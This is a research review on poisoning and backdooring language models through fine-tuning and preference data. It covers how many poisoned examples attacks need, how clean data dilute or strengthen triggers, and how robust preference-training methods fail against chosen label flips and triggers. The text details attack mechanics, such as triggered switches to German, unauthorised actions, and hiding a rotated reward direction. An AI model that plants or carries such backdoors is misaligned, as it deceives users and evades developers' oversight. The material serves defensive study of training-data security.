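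In the Llama experiment, half of the harmful requests were poisoned, however much clean data the team added. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, and all the other clean examples were harmless. This made the attack easier than the falling overall share of poisoned data suggests. A developer with a larger safety dataset would normally have more refusals too, and the experiment does not test whether those would weaken the backdoor.

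### Dilution near the threshold

Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula to describe their Llama results. With m poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they got

attack success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m).

The table applies it to two dataset sizes.

| Poisoned examples (m) | Success at n = 1,000 | Success at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

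Clean data dilutes the poison in these experiments, but the effect is large only when the attack barely works. To keep success at 50%, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 20 in the larger. In general, the required number grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n. The formula describes this range of data but is a poor basis for extrapolation, because an automated search picked it from many candidates. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. For their pretraining experiments, the same search returned a formula that does not contain n.

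An older experiment on models that match images with text shows the same pattern. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, the attack stayed effective in datasets of up to a million examples, then weakened at two and three million. A study that tests only with more poisoned examples than the attack needs could miss the effect of dilution altogether.

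### Where the poison falls in training

Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, to study how the arrangement of poisoned examples matters. They resumed its pretraining halfway through and inserted batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each update) in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

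Putting more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch made the attack less efficient. With 1,024 examples per batch, a thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. If an attacker's few examples landed at random places in the training data, they would be spread across batches automatically.

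Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. In Pythia, attack success declined slowly over more than a thousand clean steps, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced attack success to nearly zero.

Training on clean data first made the backdoor harder to plant in Llama but not in Pythia. Pythia learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches whether it was a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost finished. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but the attack needed about 100 at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

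Relevant clean examples removed the backdoor much faster. After poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German, the team trained it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut attack success substantially, and 100 brought it below 30%. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but they all contradicted the planted behaviour.

### A minimum of 750 examples in another task

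The number of poisoned examples an attack needs differs greatly between tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to take an unauthorised action when a trigger was present. They did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted an attack as successful if the model took the action on at least 90% of triggered requests.

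No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Grouped by poisoned share, the runs look like this:

| Poisoned share | Successful runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 | 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 | 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 | 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 | 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 | 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 | 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

As the poisoned share increases, success rises from none of the runs to all of them, with one dip that could easily be chance, so Pallakonda and colleagues' claim that there is no steady trend seems too strong. But a higher share usually also meant more poisoned examples, so the table can't separate the two effects. The failures below 750 poisoned examples are better evidence that the number matters. Still, the clean data varied only fourfold, and results near the threshold were erratic. Attack success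 ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed.

The clean examples instead helped the model learn to take the action only when the trigger was present. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model took the action on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27 runs.

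### When clean data make the poison stronger

Clean data can even be necessary for a backdoor to form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that such data can pass a trait to a student model that starts from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning.

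A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no one.

More data also means more training steps, so the team trained another student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken. It still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

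With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the height and location of the peak are both imprecise.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect outside subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples gave obsolete names for birds and the clean ones gave current names. In another, a small image classifier learned to label digits that had a white patch as 7s.

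| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with poison only | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreading patched digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

All three rows measure behaviour on inputs unlike the poisoned ones. In the last row, for example, the poisoned digits were 0 to 4 and the test digits were 5, 6, 8 and 9. On new images of 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without clean data. The clean examples therefore made the backdoor spread to new kinds of input, but the model could learn it on the original kind without them.

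The effect was weaker when the clean data resembled the poison less. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming how a task was graded, and the team measured how often the student gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The student did so 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present and it had been trained on poison alone. The rate was 15.7% with 20% poison and clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions as the clean data, and 6.0% with maths problems. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

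Adding clean data did weaken the attack when there were few poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rates stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean lists.

Clarke and colleagues link the decline to batches that contain fewer than one poisoned example on average. That can't be a general limit, because GPT-3.5-turbo learned its German backdoor with a batch size of one when fewer than one example in a thousand was poisoned. A number list presumably carries a much fainter signal than a full answer in German.

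In the same paper, clean data clearly diluted the effect of poisoned examples that had no trigger. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples cut this to between 3% and 6%, about the level of the original model. The team then added a trigger to the poisoned examples, a system prompt that called the model malicious. With the same amount of clean data, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned when this prompt was present, while the rate without it stayed low. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the misalignment, but a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger in runs with 6,000 poisoned examples.

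### How clean examples shift the effect to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, so the poisoned data alone can't establish which of the two goes with the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they rule out the task as the explanation.

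Suppose there are m poisoned and k clean examples. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned data, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts of it that the fit assigns to the task and the trigger. Leaving out noise, the fit minimises

m(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + qk·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples and the second is the error on the clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a network represents the whole task more strongly than a single name and so needs less weight to base a response on the task.

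At the minimum, the derivatives are zero, which gives

c·b_trig = (a + qk)·b_task = m(θ − b_task − b_trig).

Solving for the trigger's part of the trait gives

b_trig/θ = 1/(1 + c/m + c/(a + qk)).

The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples (k) | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely related (q = 0.01) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
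| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 6% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 37% | 3% |

On a chat prompt that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with numbers, only the trigger's part matters. More clean data of the right kind therefore strengthens the behaviour, up to a limit of 1/(1 + c/m), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The limit is 77% here but would be 21% with 400 poisoned examples, so adding clean data cannot make up for having too few poisoned ones.

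For a fixed total, the best poisoned share under the formula is √q/(1 + √q), which is never above 50%. A peak at 30% corresponds to a q of about 0.18.

Measurements inside two of the students fit this account. Clarke and colleagues identified the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts the original model's internal state, then measured how far each student's internal state had shifted in that direction. In the student trained only on poisoned examples, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael. The internal state changed much less for other names, and that change was almost unrelated to German.

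Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, although the regression implies that poisoned data alone should never be enough. The regression also omits batch size and the training algorithm, both of which mattered in the experiments.

### What changes with preference pairs

In Clarke's experiments, the test questions did not involve the training task, so the clean examples provided no direct evidence against the planted behaviour. Clean preference pairs often do provide such evidence. In the attack by Rando and Tramèr, for example, the clean pairs mark harmful answers as worse, while the attacker wants the model to prefer those answers when the trigger is present.

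The same kind of regression can represent this conflict. Let the target score for a harmful answer be −1 in clean pairs and +1 in poisoned ones. With a very large number of clean pairs, the weight on harmful answers in general settles at −1. The trigger then has to supply a change of 2, against the penalty c. The fit gives it 2m/(m + c), so a harmful answer to a triggered prompt ends up with a score of

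−1 + 2m/(m + c) = (m − c)/(m + c).

Adding clean pairs lowers this score, but never below this limit, which does not depend on the number of clean pairs. If m is greater than c, the trigger still reverses the preference. With c = 1,500, for example, 4,500 poisoned pairs give a score of +0.5 whether there are a million clean pairs or a billion.

This conclusion depends on how the penalty scales. The regression sums the errors on all examples and keeps the penalty fixed. If a developer instead averages the errors with a fixed penalty, c grows in proportion to the dataset, so the attacker needs a constant share to keep the same score. Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters can therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

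Similarly, when a neural network trains for a fixed number of passes, each example contributes the same number of updates regardless of dataset size, so the poison's total effect depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. All the language-model experiments above that added clean fine-tuning data to a fixed amount of poison also lengthened training. Only the small image classifier trained for the same number of steps with and without the extra data. If a developer doubled the dataset with clean examples but kept the number of steps constant, the model would see poisoned examples only half as often on average. The language-model experiments do not establish that the attack would still work in that case.

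### What this means for a fixed share

If an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, a fixed share becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows. The table shows how large a dataset must be for a given poisoned share to reach 250 examples, the number that worked in pretraining, or 750, the minimum in *SilentCall*.

| Poisoned share | Dataset size for 250 poisoned examples | Dataset size for 750 poisoned examples |
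|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 million | 7.5 million |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 75,000 |

The thresholds for preference learning could be quite different, but a fixed share of a larger dataset would still contain more poisoned pairs. If a company hires more raters from the same pool, an attack that failed on the smaller dataset could succeed on the larger one. An experiment that reports only the share at which an attack failed is therefore weak evidence that the same share would be safe at a larger scale.

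Adding clean data should reduce the harm that a fixed number of poisoned documents does to a model's average quality, even if those documents still plant a working backdoor. Halder and colleagues found that poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text by Cε^a, a power law in the poisoned share ε. They also prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage should normally grow as ε². In that case, a hundred times more clean data with the same amount of poison would reduce the damage ten-thousandfold. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed during training and with model size, so the actual reduction would differ.

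In Seddik and Seddik's theory, extra clean data weaken a trigger of constant strength. The backdoor experiments do not match this theory, perhaps because the clean data did not contain the trigger phrases.

### The evidence from preference training

No published experiment appears to hold the number of poisoned preference pairs constant, vary the number of clean pairs over a wide range, and train with DPO or a reward model. The closest is by Hillel and colleagues, who tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model accept false financial news. They used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

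With 200 poisoned votes in a dataset of 2,000, the model picked the false statement in 80.7% of multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 clean ones, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters most. They suggest this is because the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while most clean feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract them.

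The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With datasets of up to 5,000 votes, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its pre-attack answers on both the false news and a set of invented facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the planted claim. The attack on code worked better, producing insecure code in 60% of answers when 10% of votes were poisoned. So a number of poisoned votes that is enough to change a model's choice between two statements may be far too small to change what it writes.

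Hillel and colleagues tested DPO at only one dataset size, with 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000. Their DPO figures are much lower than their KTO figures, although they call the results comparable. For the invented facts, they report an effect on multiple-choice questions of 11% under DPO and 51% to 65% under KTO.

DPO also limited the attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). With 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models ranked nearly all the poisoned training pairs the way the attacker wanted, but they didn't often write such answers to new prompts. DPO may therefore require more poisoned examples than supervised fine-tuning, even if the required number is constant for DPO too.

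For reward models, the only hint comes from comparing two datasets in *Best-of-Venom*. The larger reward model learned the favourable attack about equally well from both, although the poisoned share was more than four times as high in the helpfulness data as in the online votes. The numbers of poisoned pairs were closer, which fits the idea that the number matters more than the share, but the datasets also differ in content. In a separate test on the helpfulness data, the attack became weaker and less consistent when there were 1,000 poisoned pairs or fewer.

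One result from the reinforcement-learning stage suggests the opposite. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor was weaker after two passes at a poisoned share of 3% than after one pass at 5%, even though the language model saw more poisoned prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). They take this as a sign that the share matters more than the number. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share, because repeating a prompt is different from adding a new one and the reward model used in the 5% run had been trained on more poisoned data.

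Training on clean preference data can also weaken a backdoor planted earlier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate of over 90%. After DPO on clean pairs, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters behaved about the same with and without the trigger.

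## Training methods built for corrupted preferences

A flipped label without a trigger usually conflicts with honest labels on similar pairs, and a training method can use that conflict to limit the damage. Ordinary DPO instead gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model disagrees with its label. Researchers have proposed several replacements that might make a fixed poisoned share less harmful as the dataset grows. None can do so in the worst case, because the lower bound for a fixed share applies to every method, so any improvement has to come from assumptions that rule out the worst-case adversary.

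### Four ways to treat a pair the model contradicts

In what follows, a pair's margin is positive if the model agrees with the label and negative if it contradicts it.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M, which gives each pair its own adjustable shift δ. The probability of the observed label becomes σ(margin + δ), and a penalty of λ|δ| keeps most shifts at zero. If the model contradicts a label strongly enough, the best shift raises margin + δ to log(1/λ − 1), so the pair's weight in the gradient stays at λ even if the model contradicts the label more strongly.

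*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines two defences. Its loss gives a pair less weight once the model strongly contradicts the pair's label. It also pauses training to discard the pairs with the highest loss, 20% of the data in the main experiments, and replaces some of them with new pairs that include the model's own answers.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) proposed Hölder-DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. It uses a redescending loss, so a pair's influence falls toward zero as its label contradicts the model's preference more strongly.

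The newest of the four methods, RW-DPO, can also reverse a label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight w, the probability that its label matches the true preference. At w = 1, a pair counts as it would in standard DPO. At w = ½ it has no effect, and below ½ it trains the model towards the rejected answer.

The table gives a pair's weight in the gradient relative to that of a pair on which the model is undecided. It uses λ = 0.5 for R3M as an example and the main published settings for ROPO's loss and Hölder-DPO. A negative weight means the pair trains the model against its label.

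| Method | Margin 3 | Margin 0 | Margin −3 | Margin −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.09 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| R3M | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ROPO, before discarding pairs | 0.17 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| RW-DPO, if it fully reverses contradicted labels | 0.09 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.005 |

All four methods, like the trimmed likelihood of Mandal and colleagues, use the model's current predictions to decide which labels are suspect. If the model already predicts the adversary's preferences, its predictions contradict the honest labels, and a method that ignores or reverses contradicted labels can entrench the error.

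### What the guarantees for R3M and Hölder-DPO require

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for R3M in a setting with a finite number K of prompt–answer combinations, each with its own reward. With m corrupted pairs among n, the mean squared error of the fitted margins is at most

(4/γ²)·(4m/n + C₀K/n),

where C₀ is a constant and γ is p(1−p) at the largest margin the assumptions allow, including the shift. If m is fixed, both terms fall as 1/n. If m is a fixed share ε of the data, the first term stays at 4ε, and the contamination part of the root-mean-square error is 4√ε/γ. Zhou, Wu and Orabona's bound for ordinary training has the same √ε/γ form. Bukharin and colleagues therefore claim consistency only when the number of corrupted pairs grows more slowly than n.

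Even then, the theorem does not show that R3M improves on ordinary training, because it sets the penalty so high that every fitted shift is zero. A shift of size δ adds δ/n to the penalty but can reduce the average loss only by less than that, so R3M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. In practice, R3M uses a smaller penalty, which the theorem does not cover.

Fujisawa and colleagues analyse Hölder-DPO using the influence function, which measures how the fitted model responds to a very small share of flipped labels. They prove that under Hölder-DPO a flipped pair's influence approaches zero as its label becomes more implausible, and that DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

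The extension of the argument to a large share assumes that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability. In the main setting, what matters is the square of this probability. It is about 0.00004 for a flipped pair with a true margin of 5, so the assumption is reasonable there, but it rises to 0.07 at a margin of 1 and 0.20 at a margin of 0.2. Flipping close pairs, as RankPoison does, therefore violates the assumption.

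### How much one label reveals

Luo and colleagues calculate how well anyone could detect a flip from a single label, even knowing the true margin M. If flipped and honest labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

1/(1 + e^|M|).

This is also the probability that an honest rater votes for the less popular answer. A flipped label looks the same as an honest minority vote, so no method can do better.

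The last two columns of the next table extend the calculation to lower rates of random flipping. They show what share of the labels that contradict the true preference were flipped.

| True margin | Honest win rate | Lowest detection error | Share that are flips at a 1% flip rate | Share that are flips at a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 3% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7% | 17% | 69% |
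| 5 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 60% | 94% |

When flips are rare, most of the surprising labels are honest unless the preference is very clear. At a 1% flip rate and a margin of 3, a method that discarded every surprising label would remove about five honest labels for each flipped one.

Collecting more pairs does not make individual flips easier to find, because each new pair adds one label and one unknown. With 100,000 pairs at a margin of 5, the best possible test still makes about 670 mistakes. Identifying every flip requires margins of order log n, where n is the number of pairs. Log n is 11.5 for 100,000 pairs, which corresponds to a win rate of 99.999%, and 16.1 for 10 million pairs.

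Real preferences are much less clear than this. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all their pairs had the same margin, that margin would be about 1.65, and the best possible test would be wrong 16% of the time.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses several labels on the same pair. It takes the share q of votes for one answer and trains against the worst win rate within √(ρq(1−q)) of q, where ρ sets the degree of caution. If 7 of 10 raters prefer an answer and ρ is 0.1, the range of win rates is about 0.56 to 0.84. With a single label, q is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and the method is identical to DPO.

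### Recovering a direction at a fixed flipped share

RW-DPO works as follows:

1. Train a model with ordinary DPO.
2. Divide each pair's margin by a robust measure of how much the margins vary.
3. Keep w = 1 for pairs where the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly, and lower w for the others.
4. Retrain with these weights, then repeat steps 2 to 4.

A penalty discourages low weights, but it stops growing once w is small enough. A strongly contradicted pair can therefore reach w = 0, which reverses its label.

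Luo and colleagues analyse this procedure for a linear reward with a fixed number of features. The direction of the reward's weight vector θ determines which answer wins each comparison, and its length determines how clear the preferences are. Luo and colleagues prove that the error in the direction tends to zero as n grows, even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. The shares of missed flips and of honest labels wrongly flagged also tend to zero. R3M's bound does not guarantee this convergence when the flipped share is fixed.

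The theorem does not cover the scale, so it is compatible with a permanent bias from contamination. For example, random flips at a rate below 50% shrink the margins but do not change which answer wins. Only close comparisons carry information about the scale, and in those comparisons a flip looks just like ordinary disagreement. If flips keep occurring at a constant rate among close pairs, they bias every estimate of the scale.

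The true margins must also grow faster than log n. Honest labels then become nearly noise-free as the dataset grows, which makes most flips detectable. Collecting more pairs from the same raters does not have this effect, because their disagreements persist and the margins do not grow.

RW-DPO's most restrictive assumption is that the direction of the first DPO fit converges to the true one. The method then preserves that direction while it corrects the labels. Luo and colleagues expect ordinary DPO to meet this condition if flips are independent of the features and the feature differences are spread evenly in all directions. In that case, more data would restore the direction even without RW-DPO.

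An adversary can violate the condition with a small share of flips. If the feature differences are spread evenly and the labels are nearly noise-free, a reward direction 18 degrees from the true one disagrees with it on 10% of pairs. By flipping exactly those labels, the adversary produces the data that the wrong direction would generate without any flips. DPO then learns the wrong direction, leaving RW-DPO almost nothing to correct. With 1% of labels, the adversary can hide a 1.8-degree rotation in the same way, however large the dataset is.

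Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips of this kind can mislead the initial fit and that RW-DPO would stay near that fit. The theorems also don't cover their language-model experiments, because the settings keep the weight of every flagged pair above ½. With those settings, RW-DPO gives suspicious labels less weight but never reverses them.

### Simulated flips

The table shows how much the pattern of flips affected the fitted reward in Luo and colleagues' simulations. It gives the average angle between the fitted and true reward directions, so lower is better.

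| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | Fit on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40%, at random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| 10–40%, tied to an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| 5–10%, only on clear pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When only clear pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO removed about 80% of the extra error in direction. It flagged 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the unflipped ones. When the flips depended on a feature, it removed only about 6% of the extra error.

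Under random flips, the direction of the learned weights hardly improved, but their total error relative to the size of the true weights fell from 0.632 to 0.381, so most of the gain came from a better scale. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which can reveal the right scale, so a developer without such data may gain less.

### Random flips in language models

For their language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared RW-DPO with rDPO, which corrects for a known random flip rate, and with the strongest recent alternative, from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which treats each pair as a mixture of correctly labelled, flipped and tied, depending on the model's margin. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

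| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's win rate did not fall even with 30% of labels flipped. But it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones, so most flipped labels kept their full weight. PLC-DPO did as well, although by Luo and colleagues' measure it corrected flipped and unflipped pairs equally. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. Part of their advantage may therefore come from training less aggressively on all pairs rather than from finding the bad ones.

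ROPO also withstood heavy random noise in Liang and colleagues' experiments. On UltraFeedback, with Mistral-7B as the base model, its win rate against a fixed reference model fell from 91.1% with no added flips to 87.7% with 40% of pairs flipped, while DPO's fell from 90.6% to 82.7%. Liang and colleagues call discarding pairs the most effective part of ROPO, but at 40% flips the new loss alone raised the win rate by 3.7 points and discarding pairs added only 1.7.

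ROPO's benefit does not carry over to every dataset. Cho and colleagues compared methods on preference data without added label flips. After training on UltraFeedback, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons with DPO. Across all 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark, its win rate averaged 46.7%, with a low of 12.7%.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped at random. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and DPO won 58.0%. With a 12-billion-parameter base model, the rates were 64.7% and 60.2%. In this test, the larger model did not gain more from Hölder-DPO than the smaller one did.

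Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of labels that are wrong, but the estimate depends on a setting called γ. In a test on a small model, GPT2-large, with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate ranged from 24% to 44% as γ varied from 1 to 8. The test data excluded pairs whose answers were close in quality, which made flips easier to recognise. Even so, a developer who did not know the true rate could not tell from these estimates which setting was right.

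One of the R3M experiments, on simulated robot-control tasks, is closer to a deliberate attack because it reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences. The next table gives the robot's performance as a fraction of its performance when trained with the true reward. The shares in the headings assume batches of 64 pairs, which the paper's figure of 6.25% implies.

| Task | 6.25%: standard | 6.25%: R3M | 25%: standard | 25%: R3M |
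|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M usually did better, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Neither method learned the tasks well at the higher rate. Random flips at the same rate leave every majority intact, so success against them is weak evidence that a method protects against flips an adversary chooses.

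These results on real and simulated tasks compare flip rates, not dataset sizes. A method that loses little at 30% flips reduces the damage at the dataset size tested, but the remaining damage could still stop shrinking as the dataset grows.

### Could a better model make these methods work better?

These methods rely on the model's own judgement, so a more capable model might help them pick out bad labels. In Cho and colleagues' main comparison, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO over seven benchmarks was 54% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Cho and colleagues suggest that stronger models give more accurate margins.

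However, the comparison used no added flips, so it does not show that the larger model is better at finding them. Cho and colleagues warn that early mistakes can reinforce themselves, because the model's judgement determines which labels it learns from. They try to limit this by starting with ordinary DPO and making only small corrections when the evidence is weak.

### Why a trigger may get past these methods

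Fu and colleagues compared five preference losses in PoisonBench, using Llama-2-7B and triggered attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. IPO trains the model towards a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair. SimPO computes its reward without a reference model, and SLiC-HF uses a ranking loss. A low stealth score means that the poison also changed the model's behaviour when the trigger was absent.

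| Loss | Attack success: helpfulness | Attack success: harmlessness | Average attack success | Average stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 93.50 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 95.09 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 95.36 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 95.66 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 88.39 |

Although rDPO is designed for noisy labels, it reduced average attack success by only 1.4 points. IPO reduced it by 7.3 points, but its stealth score for helpfulness was 78.6, which means its helpfulness score changed by about 21 points even without the trigger, compared with 12 for DPO. A developer would be more likely to notice the attack, but ordinary users could also get worse answers.

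IPO's result also suggests that resistance to flipped labels is a different property from resistance to triggers. Fujisawa and colleagues show that a flipped pair can have unlimited influence under IPO, which by that measure makes IPO the least robust of the losses they analyse. Yet IPO had the lowest attack success here. Fu and colleagues think this is partly because it overfits less than DPO.

PoisonBench does not include R3M, ROPO, Hölder-DPO or RW-DPO, so their response to triggers can only be inferred. A randomly flipped label continues to conflict with the model's predictions because many honest pairs support the opposite preference. No honest pairs contradict poisoned pairs that contain a new trigger. Once a flexible model has learned the rule behind the poisoned pairs, their labels match its predictions, which gives them positive margins and low losses. RW-DPO would then give them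 w = 1, and nothing in their losses would lead ROPO to discard them.

A defender could still exploit the order in which a model learns. Before the model learns the planted rule, its general preference for harmless answers makes a poisoned label look wrong. In the James Bond attack on supervised fine-tuning, the model learned its ordinary task well before it learned the planted behaviour. A method that discarded suspect pairs between those two points might remove much of the poison. However, RW-DPO begins with a complete DPO fit, and the model may already have learned the planted rule by then. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the DPO-trained models ranked nearly all the poisoned training pairs the way the attacker wanted.

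Trim-K, a method by Yang and colleagues, removes the K pairs that would change the gradient most if their labels were flipped. It does not rely on the model's judgement. In a log-linear model, the size of this change depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, so the developer can calculate it before training and without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K helps most when the attacker concentrates on these high-impact pairs.

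The guarantee for Trim-K covers any set of up to K label flips, including those an attacker could choose to mislead RW-DPO. But the bound on the gradient error is of order K/n, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows if the share of flipped pairs is fixed, and removing honest pairs adds further error. The explicit bound is always at least as large as the largest error the same flips could cause without any defence. The guarantee also covers only label flips in existing pairs, so it doesn't apply when an attacker adds a trigger to the prompts.

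## How much corruption real preference data contain, and how it grows

Most of the theory and experiments so far take the poisoned share ε as given. Developers don't know ε, and can't work it out from the data if the bad labels can take any form. Researchers can measure how often labels in public datasets conflict with other judgements. The resulting noise rates are high, but they combine honest disagreement, carelessness and any attacks.

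### Where the 25% figure comes from

Fujisawa and colleagues, who developed Hölder-DPO, write that preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels and that HH-RLHF reportedly contains over 25% inconsistent feedback. One work they cite for the second figure, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), proposes a new reward for RLHF and doesn't measure mislabelling.

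In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders and averaged their score margins for each pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the average favoured the answer the rater had rejected. GPT-4's preferences tended to match those of the reward models. On validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels the reward models supported most strongly, but with only 16.4% of the 500 they contradicted most strongly.

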